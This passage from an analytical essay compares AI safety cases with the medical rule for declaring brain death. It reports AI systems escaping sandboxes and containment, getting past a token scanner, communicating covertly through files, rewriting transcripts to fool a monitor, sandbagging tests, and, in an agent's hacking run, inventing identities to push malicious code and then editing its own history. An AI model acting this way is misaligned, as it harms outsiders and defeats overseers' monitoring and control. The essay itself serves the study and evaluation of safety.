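A waiting period for a finished model is therefore only as useful as the work people do during it. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 10,000 sessions. A developer needs about 30,000 sessions to have a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. A hundred employees who each run ten sessions a day would take a month, while 10,000 users at the same rate would take about seven hours. A rule that copied the doctors and set a number of hours would treat these two cases differently, although they provide the same number of observations. A required number of sessions, or of hours of red-teaming, would make more sense.

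Elapsed time still matters because some failures appear only after a model has worked on a task for a while. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a session in which a long-running model spent an hour looking for a hole in its sandbox before it found one. In a half-hour test, the model would have appeared to respect its limits. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions as sessions grew longer.

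The argument that a model doesn't change while the developer waits also holds only if its weights are the whole system. An agent with a memory can behave differently next week because of a note it saved today, and further training or a new tool can change its behavior more. Agents can also store information in unexpected places. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another wrote files to an internal software library and used it as a message board, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Testing one agent at a time would not have revealed that they were communicating this way.

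Waiting can reveal something new about an agent that keeps learning, as it does about a patient with a brain injury. But the injury mostly finishes developing within days, whereas the agent may never stop changing. Its clean results go out of date, so the developer has to start observing again after each substantial change.

### Replaying real conversations

Developers can build tests from real usage to remove many of the clues that a model is being tested. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking a real conversation between a user and an older model, deleting the model's last reply, and having the new model write another. AI graders check the new replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of replies that show each kind is a forecast of how often it will occur after release. An automated audit also looks for kinds that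 nobody has listed. After release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real traffic to check the forecast.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from sexual content to lying about tool use. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes, although they had updated the method after the model's release.

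When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 92% of cases. OpenAI's existing test, which uses prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, was right in 54%, barely better than chance. The company was using that test in its launch decisions. This comparison covers only disallowed content, because the existing test doesn't measure deception and similar behaviour. Across all the tracked categories, the simulation predicted the right direction 84% of the time.

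The typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, OpenAI might have predicted 15 or about 7. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor worked about as well overall. The simulation beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9, and a developer doesn't know beforehand which categories will change. OpenAI acknowledges that the method sometimes makes large errors, so a predicted increase could be real or an artefact of the simulation.

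The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2, 21 times as many, so the forecast made the model look safer than it was. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulation and the real service, and estimate that without these the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Calculator hacking was also the method's main success, though it is only one behaviour and a fairly common one. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an audit of the simulated conversations would have revealed it before that model's release.

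The replays worked very well at removing evaluation awareness. When asked to sort transcripts into tests and real use, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the replays as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real conversations and at least 98.9% of the traditional tests. This is stronger evidence than a model not mentioning that it is being tested, because GPT-5.2 couldn't tell replays from real conversations even when asked to. A more capable model might notice clues that GPT-5.2 missed.

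Agents are harder to simulate because their tools have to respond. Letting an untested agent use real tools could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict. OpenAI therefore had another model simulate the tools' responses, giving it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past responses and read-only access to some services. It tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff. A judge model shown a real and a simulated session mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator had none of these aids, the rate was 11.6%. But GPT-5.4 both simulated the tools and judged the sessions, so it could have overlooked its own unrealistic details.

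Replays are least useful for the rarest harms. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A catastrophe that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. The method also replaces only one reply in a conversation that a user had with an older model, so it doesn't show what people will try once they learn what the new model can do. An ordinary request, such as help with an essay, also gives a model little opportunity to do anything catastrophic.

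Outsiders can use a weaker version of the method. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. In 63.9% of comparisons, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less. An auditor with access to the new model could therefore make a rough forecast without relying on the developer's choice of conversations.

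### Suppressing the recognition of a test

Real conversations contain few chances to cause a disaster, so developers have to stage some, and models often recognise that these are staged. Researchers can try to suppress that recognition inside the model, much as doctors give an antidote to a sedative instead of waiting for it to wear off.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applies the technique to six models with public weights. The researchers look for a direction in the model's activations that distinguishes tests from ordinary conversation. They then change the activations *a* at a given layer to

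*a* + *αc*

where *c* points in that direction and *α* sets the strength. A positive *α* pushes the model towards treating the situation as a test, and a negative one pushes it away. The researchers scale *c* to match the average size of the model's activations, so that the strength means roughly the same thing in different layers.

A developer can run the same scenario with and without suppressing the model's recognition that it is being tested. This comparison checks what cheema calls "evaluation invariance", the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. If the model behaves worse under suppression, the original clean result may have depended on its recognising the test, and the developer should not take that result at face value.

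In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research ran an experiment that altered a model's written reasoning instead of its activations. The Decoder reports that removing the model's statements that it was being tested increased covert actions, and adding such statements reduced them. The model's good behaviour in those tests therefore depended partly on its belief that it was being tested.

Anthropic suppressed Claude Mythos Preview's internal representation of being evaluated. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the results in the model's system card, the model then became more willing to help people misuse it and to follow harmful instructions from whoever had set it up. The suppression had little effect on deception, power-seeking or self-preservation, the behaviours that matter most for scheming. But when Anthropic did the same with Claude Opus 4.7, deception rose by more than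 it had in earlier models, so a developer needs to repeat the experiment for each new model.

These results are hard to interpret because suppression may change more than the model's belief about being tested. In one transcript described in the summary, a user tried to get Mythos Preview to help with an illegal online marketplace, and the model refused on what appeared to be ethical grounds. A tool that translates activations into words described the situation as an "adversarial safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation". If the model represents being tested and being manipulated in similar ways, suppressing the representation of being tested could also make it less alert to manipulation. It would then help with misuse more often, even if its earlier refusals had nothing to do with being tested.

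Anthropic compared six steering conditions and, according to the summary, misaligned behaviour was generally more common in those with more evaluation awareness. This is another reason for caution, because we would expect the opposite if awareness were simply restraining the model.

Suppression can also damage the model. One participant in a discussion on a forum page by Ivanov doubted that developers could suppress awareness in a frontier model without affecting its performance in ways that are hard to measure, and pointed out that Anthropic had not rerun all its alignment tests with awareness suppressed. A developer could check for damage by pushing the activations equally hard in random directions. If that causes as much misbehaviour as suppression does, damage is the more likely explanation.

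Unchanged behaviour is ambiguous too. The model may behave well whether or not it thinks it is being tested, or the researchers may have suppressed only part of its awareness of the test. The experiment can therefore cast doubt on a clean result more easily than it can confirm one.

People without access to a model's activations can do the reverse and tell the model that it is being tested, as peralice did with the added line that made Claude Fable 5.2 cheat far less. Across the whole benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. But peralice tentatively concludes that the two models lie, exaggerate and exploit weak graders about equally often, and that Fable 5.2 is better mainly at avoiding recognisable traps. A developer who relied on the benchmark would have thought Fable 5.2 three times as honest as Opus 5.5.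 If the added line had made no difference, the result would have been hard to interpret, because the model might already have known it was being tested.

### Staged release as observation time

A developer can also learn more by giving the model to a few people first. At OpenAI, a safety review must approve both the model and its safeguards before the model moves from research to staff use, and again before public release. 日本時事新聞 reports the main conditions.

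| Move | What OpenAI does first |
|---|---|
| From research to staff use | Tests the model's alignment and how easy it is to monitor; replays past coding sessions; installs the same filters against misuse as in the public version |
| From staff use to public release | Runs more safety tests and automated attacks; publishes the results; has outsiders test the most capable models; reviews the alerts from staff use |

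As the newspaper describes them, these conditions don't include a minimum number of days or sessions, so a model that few employees used for a week could meet them as easily as one that thousands used for months.

Staff use of OpenAI's long-running model revealed how persistently it worked around barriers. OpenAI had told the model to post some results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service. But the instructions for the benchmark it was working on said to post them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and the model broke out of its sandbox to do so. On another task, a scanner blocked the model from using a password-like token, so it split the token in two and reassembled it later. Earlier models had usually stopped at such barriers, so tests designed around those models were unlikely to reveal this persistence.

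After suspending access and building new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI designed the safeguards in response to those failures. The several weeks of renewed use without a serious breach are better evidence, but OpenAI doesn't say how many sessions took place, so an outsider can't calculate an upper limit on the failure rate.

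In a staged release, a developer who observes a model in real use has already partly deployed it, whereas doctors can observe a patient during the waiting period without withdrawing any treatment. Each stage of the release therefore needs safeguards that limit the damage if the model turns out to be dangerous.

The early users also differ from the public. Employees rarely try to build weapons with their own company's model, and developers choose vetted users because they seem trustworthy. Months of use by such people without incident provide some evidence about misalignment but very little about misuse. A model that was waiting for wider access before misbehaving would also go undetected.

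Giving some users special access doesn't always create an observation period. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced two versions of one model on the same day in June. Fable 5 went to the public with safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers with some of those safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) keeps this division, and organisations can apply for the less restricted version. This is a sensible way to limit misuse, but the vetted users don't test the model before the public gets it. Some had used the older Mythos Preview, so Anthropic's earlier lessons from them were about a related model.

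### Reviews before staff use

A review before public release can come too late. The model mainly responsible for the July incident was a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release. During an internal test of hacking ability, it bypassed the controls meant to keep it off the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A review before staff use would not have prevented this either, because the model was still in the research stage.

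OpenAI has since moved some of its checks earlier. It now trains frontier models without internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break the containment. The April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during development for any model that reaches the "Critical" level, whether or not OpenAI plans to deploy it. Moving a model from research to staff use is still a large step, because the model gains access to the internet, staff messages, source code and the company's infrastructure.

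Containment can fail too, so a fast response matters. On September 20, an agent in training found a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses and used it to send a question to an outside chatbot. Monitoring caught this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the task ran for another two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. A central control can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

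Anthropic has also disclosed an internal model it doesn't plan to release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The filters in the title were supposed to stop models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Anthropic introduced them in May 2025 but did not run them on contractors' chats until April 2026. A terrorist is far less likely to be among the contractors than among the public, but the gap shows that a safeguard in the public product may be missing elsewhere.

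### What delay costs

These precautions use computing power and delay training. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power. In August, the company said it had stopped reinforcement learning on its latest model for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. From September 20 to October 1, it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to investigate the escape to the chatbot.

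Delay can also reduce safety. Anthropic says that its Mythos models have helped cyberdefenders secure critically important software, and a longer wait would have delayed that help. The company chose to release Fable 5 quickly with strict safeguards, which it expected to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions, sometimes on harmless requests. Strict safeguards can partly replace a longer wait if the danger is misuse, but they are less useful against an unnoticed flaw because nobody will have designed a safeguard for it.

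A long fixed wait would be hard to fit into current release schedules. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9 and Fable 5.2 on November 9, with Fable 5.1 in between, so the average gap between versions was two and a half months. If each version had needed three months of limited use, the next would usually have been ready before the public got the previous one. Simulated deployment is attractive partly because a developer with enough computing power can replay a million conversations without making users wait.

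Competition makes these choices harder for AI developers. A hospital that waits three days doesn't lose patients to one that waits two, but *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* reports OpenAI's argument that a developer who holds back alone can lose ground to its rivals. OpenAI wants developers to agree on a series of capability thresholds and to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. If every developer followed the same rule, waiting would put none of them at a disadvantage. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI has not yet specified the threshold or what a developer would have to do to pass.

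## How current safety cases combine their evidence

AI developers combine their evidence in a written argument that readers have to judge for themselves, whereas doctors have a written rule for turning several test results into one verdict. Anthropic has published two long arguments of this kind on misalignment: an update on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and a 186-page report covering its newer models in August. Both conclude from several kinds of evidence that the risk is small, but neither has a rule for how many kinds must agree.

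### Two pillars in April

A misaligned model can cause a disaster only if it attempts something harmful and succeeds. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic assesses these two steps separately and calls the assessments pillars. The alignment pillar concerns whether the model would try, and the security pillar concerns whether monitoring and access controls would stop it. Anthropic writes that both pillars draw on several sources of evidence that are "often independent".

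The evidence for the alignment pillar comes from the behavioural audit, trial use by staff, monitoring of training data, checks on the training tasks, experience with earlier models, and tests of how well the model can act in secret. The secrecy tests also support the security pillar, because a monitor is more likely to catch a model that hides badly. If those tests are wrong, both pillars are weaker.

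Anthropic considers three explanations for an assessment that finds no hidden danger. The model may have no dangerous tendency, it may have hidden one, or it may have one that didn't appear often or clearly enough for anyone to notice. Anthropic thinks the first explanation is much more likely. It doubts the second because the model seemed poor at hiding such tendencies, and the third because staff use probably included opportunities for every kind of harm it was considering. Anthropic explains carefully how an assessment could miss a danger, but it gives no probability for any of the three explanations.

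Several tests provide evidence that Mythos Preview is bad at concealment. In SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated tasks with a secret side job, it went undetected in about 3.8% of attempts when it wrote out long reasoning, compared with roughly zero for earlier models. Over long conversations, an AI investigator could get it to reveal a password it was supposed to protect. It was also bad at performing an action at a chosen low rate, which a model would need to do to misbehave too rarely for an audit to notice.

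These are behavioural tests, and a model could fail them on purpose to seem bad at hiding. Anthropic says it can't rule this out, since Mythos Preview can probably recognise the side-job tasks as tests. It considers deliberate failure unlikely, partly because scores on those tasks have risen plausibly from one model to the next. But in a different test, Mythos Preview had several unfairly good solutions to choose from and submitted a worse one to look less suspicious.

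Anthropic then applies the two pillars to six ways a model could do serious harm from inside the company, such as planting weaknesses in code or copying its own weights to an outside server. It lists 21 reasons for reassurance across the six, grading 11 moderate, 10 weak and none strong, yet it rates the overall risk "very low". Weak reasons can add up to a strong conclusion if they fail independently. For example, four independent barriers that each stop half of all attempts would together stop 94%. But one reason, that the model is unlikely to try, is listed for all six and rests on the same alignment assessment each time.

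### The August claims as a tree

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's models as of July 15, mainly Mythos 5 and Model 2, an unreleased model that is slightly more capable overall. The report organises its argument by kind of misalignment, whereas Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) organised its claims by source of evidence, beginning with prior expectations and the alignment assessment.

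Pervasive misalignment affects a model's behaviour across a wide range of situations, while context-dependent misalignment appears only in particular ones. Anthropic explained in April that a pervasively misaligned model has more chances to do harm and can coordinate its actions across sessions. Training is also more likely to have taught it to hide its bad behaviour, because that behaviour would have come up and lowered its reward many times. But auditors also have more chances to notice it. A model with context-dependent misalignment can pass an audit without hiding anything, because it is safe in nearly every situation the auditors try.

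The argument depends heavily on claim 1, that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence). In the tree below, a dagger marks each claim that would lose much of its support if claim 1 were false. Which claims to mark is a judgement based on how Anthropic argues each one.

- The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low.
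  - Known misalignment
    - The expected harm is low (claim 2). †
    - Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe (claim 5). †
  - Unknown pervasive misalignment
    - A severe form is very unlikely to exist (claim 3).
      - Experience with earlier models suggests that it is unlikely (3.1). †
      - Experiments with deliberately bad training suggest that it is somewhat unlikely (3.2).
      - The training of these particular models is somewhat unlikely to have produced it (3.3). †
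      - The alignment assessment makes it unlikely (3.4). †
    - Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe (claim 6). †
  - Unknown context-dependent misalignment
    - The expected harm is low (claim 4). †
    - Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe (claim 5). †
  - Everything else
    - Anthropic has considered enough of the ways harm could happen (claim 7).
    - The risk from misalignment that somebody engineers on purpose is low (claim 8).

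Claim 3 is the closest Anthropic comes to a concordance argument. Its four supporting claims range from "somewhat unlikely" to "unlikely", but its conclusion is "very unlikely". Agreement between the four claims justifies that extra confidence only if any one of them could be wrong without the others being wrong too.

Three of the four pieces of evidence could be misleading for the same reason. Anthropic saw no severe pervasive misalignment in earlier models, in the training of the new ones or in the alignment assessment, but it would have seen the same if a model had hidden its misalignment well. The fourth piece, the experiments with deliberately bad training, depends less on claim 1 because the researchers knew which models they had tried to corrupt. But Anthropic is partly reassured by how unsubtle those models were, and a more capable model might be subtler.

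Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of pervasively misaligned models can hide well enough to defeat all three lines of evidence, and that each line independently misses 20% of the rest. A single line would miss 28% of misaligned models, and three together would miss about 11%. Adding more lines of the same kind could never bring the figure below 10%, so the confidence this evidence provides depends mainly on claim 1. The first limitation Anthropic lists is that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

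### A chain of likely steps

Claim 5 has the opposite structure. For harm that Anthropic could reverse, the argument is that a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, many of them would probably happen where Anthropic monitors, monitoring would probably catch at least one, and staff would then probably prevent a catastrophe. Each step depends on the one before, so the conclusion is less certain than any single step. If every step is 80% likely, the chain has a 41% chance of holding. For the chain to be more likely than not to hold, each step must be more than about 84% likely.

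In April, Anthropic supported the first of these steps with a calculation. If a model attacks with probability *p* at each of *n* opportunities, independently, the chance that it attacks exactly once is

*np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1)

If a model attacks independently with probability *p* at each of *n* opportunities, its chance of attacking exactly once is highest when *p* = 1/*n*, and even then it is only about 37% when *n* is large. Anthropic infers that such a model would more likely than not attack either never or at least twice.

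That is correct, but it doesn't show that monitors would get a second chance. The model never attacks in 37% of cases and attacks at least twice in only 26%. When it does attack, it attacks exactly once 58% of the time. The inference is more reliable for a less careful model, since one that averaged three attacks would stop at one in only 16% of the cases where it attacked. So this part of the argument also depends on models being bad at covert strategy.

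### Conflicting results and missing error rates

Anthropic's evidence about Mythos Preview conflicted. The model was the best-aligned the company had released on nearly every measure, but staff who used early versions saw it take reckless actions to finish difficult tasks and, in rare cases, apparently cover them up. Anthropic admits that it did not know how much risk the model posed when it first deployed it internally. It added training tasks that penalised this behaviour and designed them to differ from its tests so that the tests would remain valid. It still believed that the model had no hidden goals, because the reckless actions served the tasks that users had set.

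Outside partners also found two worrying results. Andon Labs found that an early version of the model was much more aggressive than earlier Claude models in a simulated business contest with instructions to maximise profit. Another partner gave the model a research session that already contained small acts of sabotage, and it was more than twice as likely as Claude Opus 4.6 to continue the sabotage. Anthropic considers both results material but not directly applicable to its six routes to harm.

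Each of these explanations is plausible on its own. But doctors who find a normal NSE level in a patient with two bad signs are instructed to suspect an error in the other tests, and Anthropic has no equivalent instruction. It writes that many findings could make the assessment inapplicable to a later model, but it names no result that would have reversed the verdict on this model.

Anthropic publishes detection rates for parts of its monitoring, and some are low. On a difficult benchmark, the current monitor caught 87% of attacks, but only 32% when the testers buried each attack between long stretches of harmless text. Anthropic notes that this test is harder than normal use because its real monitor checks a long session many times. In a test of the system that monitors training, Mythos Preview rewrote transcripts of cheating to make them look innocent. It had up to 50 attempts at each and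 could read the monitor's reasoning, and it brought about 40% of the kinds of cheating below the level that Anthropic would treat as severe.

None of these figures measures how often an assessment that ends in "very low" would be wrong, and nobody has measured that rate. "Very low" also has no number attached, whereas Buhl and colleagues' sketch at least sets a numerical limit.

In August, Anthropic raised the rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", as The Next Web reported. Greater capability is probably the main reason, since Anthropic had predicted in April that a much more capable model with the same tendencies would probably receive a higher rating. Anthropic also made sensible use of evidence from another company. After an OpenAI research model broke into Hugging Face in July, Anthropic became less sure that ordinary training wouldn't produce severe misalignment.

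### What METR accepted and disputed

METR reviewed Anthropic's arguments several times in 2026, with different access each time. For Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, METR saw the unredacted text and other materials. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence "generally clearly represented", although more analysis would have improved some parts.

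METR was more critical of Anthropic's February account of the risks of AI automating AI research. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion. For the review, METR had access to five passages omitted from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

The August argument on misalignment received a lighter review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions during that process. Reviewers with this access can check whether the claims follow from one another, but not whether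 the transcripts support claim 1.

METR had far more access in the autumn, when it studied how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. Its access included a private version of the August report and extensive unpublished data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but differed from the company in finding it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold.

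Readers can't easily tell who was right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help rival developers. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. An outside review with deep access is more independent than one based on the company's own report, but readers can't assess its conclusions as easily when the reasons for them are secret.

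### The UK incident as a test

The UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests in July 2026 were a check that Anthropic didn't design. The institute set the tasks, ran them on its own systems and published its own account, the *Incident Report*. Seven models completed 122 runs between them. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of its 35.

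In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no real-world harm.

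Anthropic had described a milder version of this in April. It wrote that Mythos Preview would occasionally ignore instructions and common sense to finish a task when it was blocked. It said this behaviour was usually overt, and that fewer than one in 500,000 of the model's responses during internal use involved dishonesty or concealment. In an August report, it argued that the known misalignment of its newer models amounted to overzealous work on assigned tasks. The UK runs took place after the report's July 15 cut-off, and Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts when it published the report.

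The incident supports Anthropic's account of the motive. The institute also concluded that the agent acted to complete its task and that deception was a by-product. But "usually overt" poorly describes an agent that invents people and rewrites its own history. The low rate of concealment came mostly from staff giving the model ordinary work, and it did not show how the model would behave on a very hard hacking task with open internet access.

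Claim 1 held, partly by luck. The agent tried to hide and failed, but unusual network traffic triggered the alert on the fourth day of the activity, and nobody was monitoring the runs as they happened. The institute writes that the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow and depended on human vigilance. The overall rating of "low" also holds, because the incident caused no catastrophe, but this is weak support for the rating, since almost any event short of a catastrophe would be compatible with it. If Anthropic had predicted how often Mythos 5 would attack outsiders in tests like these, the result of 9 runs out of 43 could have confirmed or refuted the prediction.

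Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and three earlier ones to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It points out that previous system cards had described both problems. The institute stresses that it had never before seen risks from autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. Both accounts can be right, since Anthropic knew of the tendency but not how far it could go.

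The institute also blames its own setup. It had switched off the filters against cyberattacks, left internet access open, and never told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task look impossible to solve within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had what they needed.

One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The nine runs are therefore not independent failures, and 21% can't be treated as a general rate of misbehaviour, even for this task.

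Before the incident, Anthropic's audit, monitoring and experience with staff using the model all indicated that nothing this severe was likely. Their results matched because none of them covered this situation, so another source with the same gap would have increased the company's confidence without making its assessment more accurate.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI asks for less argument and more checkpoints. Its September 2026 guidelines call for structured safety documentation before a developer continues a frontier reinforcement-learning run. This adds a decision point during training, which partly addresses Feakins and colleagues' criticism that AI safety cases begin with a finished model. Under the reviews OpenAI described in November, a model must also meet separate sets of conditions before staff use it and before public release.

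Requiring a model to meet every condition on a list is different from requiring concordance. A test of alignment, a test of how easily people can monitor the model, and a filter against misuse support three separate claims, so if the alignment test is wrong, meeting the other two conditions does not correct the error. The doctors' rule requires at least two tests to support the same claim.

OpenAI comes closer to this with the fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits it described in December. All three can provide evidence of whether a model is misaligned, but mostly from its behaviour. Assessors from Goodfire, an interpretability company with staff working inside OpenAI, could supply a different kind of evidence. Assessors from Apollo Research, METR and Transluce could check OpenAI's interpretation of its own results. This would make the evidence more varied, but it wouldn't settle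 what happens if an assessor disagrees with the company.

OpenAI checks its forecasts from replayed conversations against actual use, and the typical forecast is wrong by a factor of 1.5. This figure covers only one method and fairly common misbehaviour, but no similar figure exists for Anthropic's ratings.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for a safety case review before an external launch once a model reaches certain capability levels, and for some large internal deployments. In 2025 the company also published 16 tests, five of stealth and 11 of situational awareness, which is how well a model understands itself and its surroundings. The tests are meant to support an inability argument, which is that a model without these abilities is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming. Like Anthropic's claim 1, the argument fails if a model deliberately does badly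 on the tests.

Outsiders have directly compared the companies on this question only once. METR's pilot study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), assessed the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running outside their developers' control. Using one assessor makes the companies easier to compare, but any mistake in its method would affect all four results.

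### What the law requires

Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed it. For serious risks, its safety chapter requires signatories to gather information that doesn't depend on the particular model, test the model, work out how harm could happen, estimate how likely and severe it would be, and monitor the model after release. They must also reduce the chance that a model deceives its testers.

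The Code allows a company to go ahead only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for uncertainty, so a company with inconclusive evidence should hold back. But the company chooses how to weigh the evidence. The Code doesn't specify how many results must agree, and a company can comply without measuring how often its whole procedure would pass a dangerous model.

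California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including risks from internal use. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators took part. The law prohibits false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer could still rely on a single test for each danger if its framework allowed this and it described the test honestly.

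### Compared with the doctors' rule

| Part of the rule | Doctors in Europe | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | At least 72 hours, and longer if sedatives remain | A 24-hour review before wide staff use, then monitored use | Reviews before staff use and before public release, with no stated minimum time |
| Confounders | Rule out sedation and similar causes first | Compares tests with real staff use; suppresses the recognition of tests in some audits | Replays real conversations and coding sessions |
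| Number of tests | At least two of six signs | None stated | None stated |
| Error rates | Measured for each sign and for the whole rule, in small studies | Measured for some audits and monitors | Measured for forecasts from replayed conversations |
| Too little agreement | Indeterminate: continue treatment and test again | A higher risk rating, or less confidence in it | The model should stay at its current stage |

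Anthropic introduced the 24-hour review with Mythos Preview. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behaviour appeared only after the review, in monitored internal use, because long tasks on connected systems are hard to test in a short time. Unlike doctors, who wait until their tests are informative before they decide, Anthropic gave the model wide internal access before it had learned about this behaviour.

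Both companies take confounders seriously. In April, Anthropic judged that evaluation awareness (the model recognizing that it is being tested) was unlikely to have undermined its conclusions, mainly because staff were using the model for real work. But staff use seldom includes extreme situations, so Anthropic relies on audits for those, and it had not tried suppressing evaluation awareness in its most realistic audits. Its main reason for discounting evaluation awareness therefore applies mostly to less extreme situations.

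The biggest difference is what happens when the evidence conflicts. Anthropic can express doubt by raising a rating from "very low" to "low", or by lowering its confidence from high to moderate, but neither change automatically stops a deployment. On November 5, METR published its view that the July models might have crossed the early warning threshold. By then, Anthropic's customers had been using Mythos 5 for almost five months.

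## A concordance rule written out and tested

No AI company has a rule that settles what happens when its evidence conflicts. The rule below is an original proposal, adapted from the European guideline for comatose patients. No developer, regulator or standards body uses it, and nobody has tried it on a real system.

### The rule

Before any result counts, the developer must meet four entry conditions:

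1. The developer names one version of the system, including its tools, memory and safeguards, and states the intended use and the dangers that the verdict will cover.
2. The developer chooses the tests in advance and gives the list to an outsider. The list sets each test's pass mark, the minimum time people will spend searching for failures, and the two tests that must agree.
3. Nobody has used these tests, or the failures they revealed, to train or select this version.
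4. The developer has checked for confounders, above all evaluation awareness, deliberate underperformance and broken tests.

The developer may then declare the system safe to deploy if three things are true:

1. The two chosen tests provide different kinds of evidence, both results are favourable, and no known shared cause could have produced both.
2. Each test has a measured miss rate for the danger in question, and the upper 95% confidence limit on that rate is at most 5%.
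3. No unfavourable result remains unexplained, whether it came from the chosen tests, other tests or real use.

In every other case the verdict is indeterminate, so the developer may put the system only to restricted use and must test it again.

The 5% limit follows medical practice. *Neuroprognostication in unconscious patients after cardiac arrest* counts a sign as highly specific for a poor outcome if its false positive rate is below 5%. The limit here is stricter because it applies to the top of the confidence interval. If two tests each miss at most 5% of dangerous systems, then at most 5% will get past both, even if the tests' errors overlap completely. The joint rate would be much lower if the errors were independent, but the rule doesn't let the developer assume that.

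Under this rule, extra tests can only block a positive verdict, so a developer gains nothing by running six tests and reporting the best two. But the rule also gives the developer a reason to run as few tests as possible, so the list has to include a minimum amount of searching, and outsiders must be free to add their own tests.

An explanation for a bad result counts only if it predicts something new and a further test confirms the prediction. Otherwise a developer could dismiss any bad result with a plausible story, and the requirement would achieve nothing. The rule allows explanations because few safe systems pass every test when there are many, so a developer who ran many tests would otherwise hold back most safe systems.

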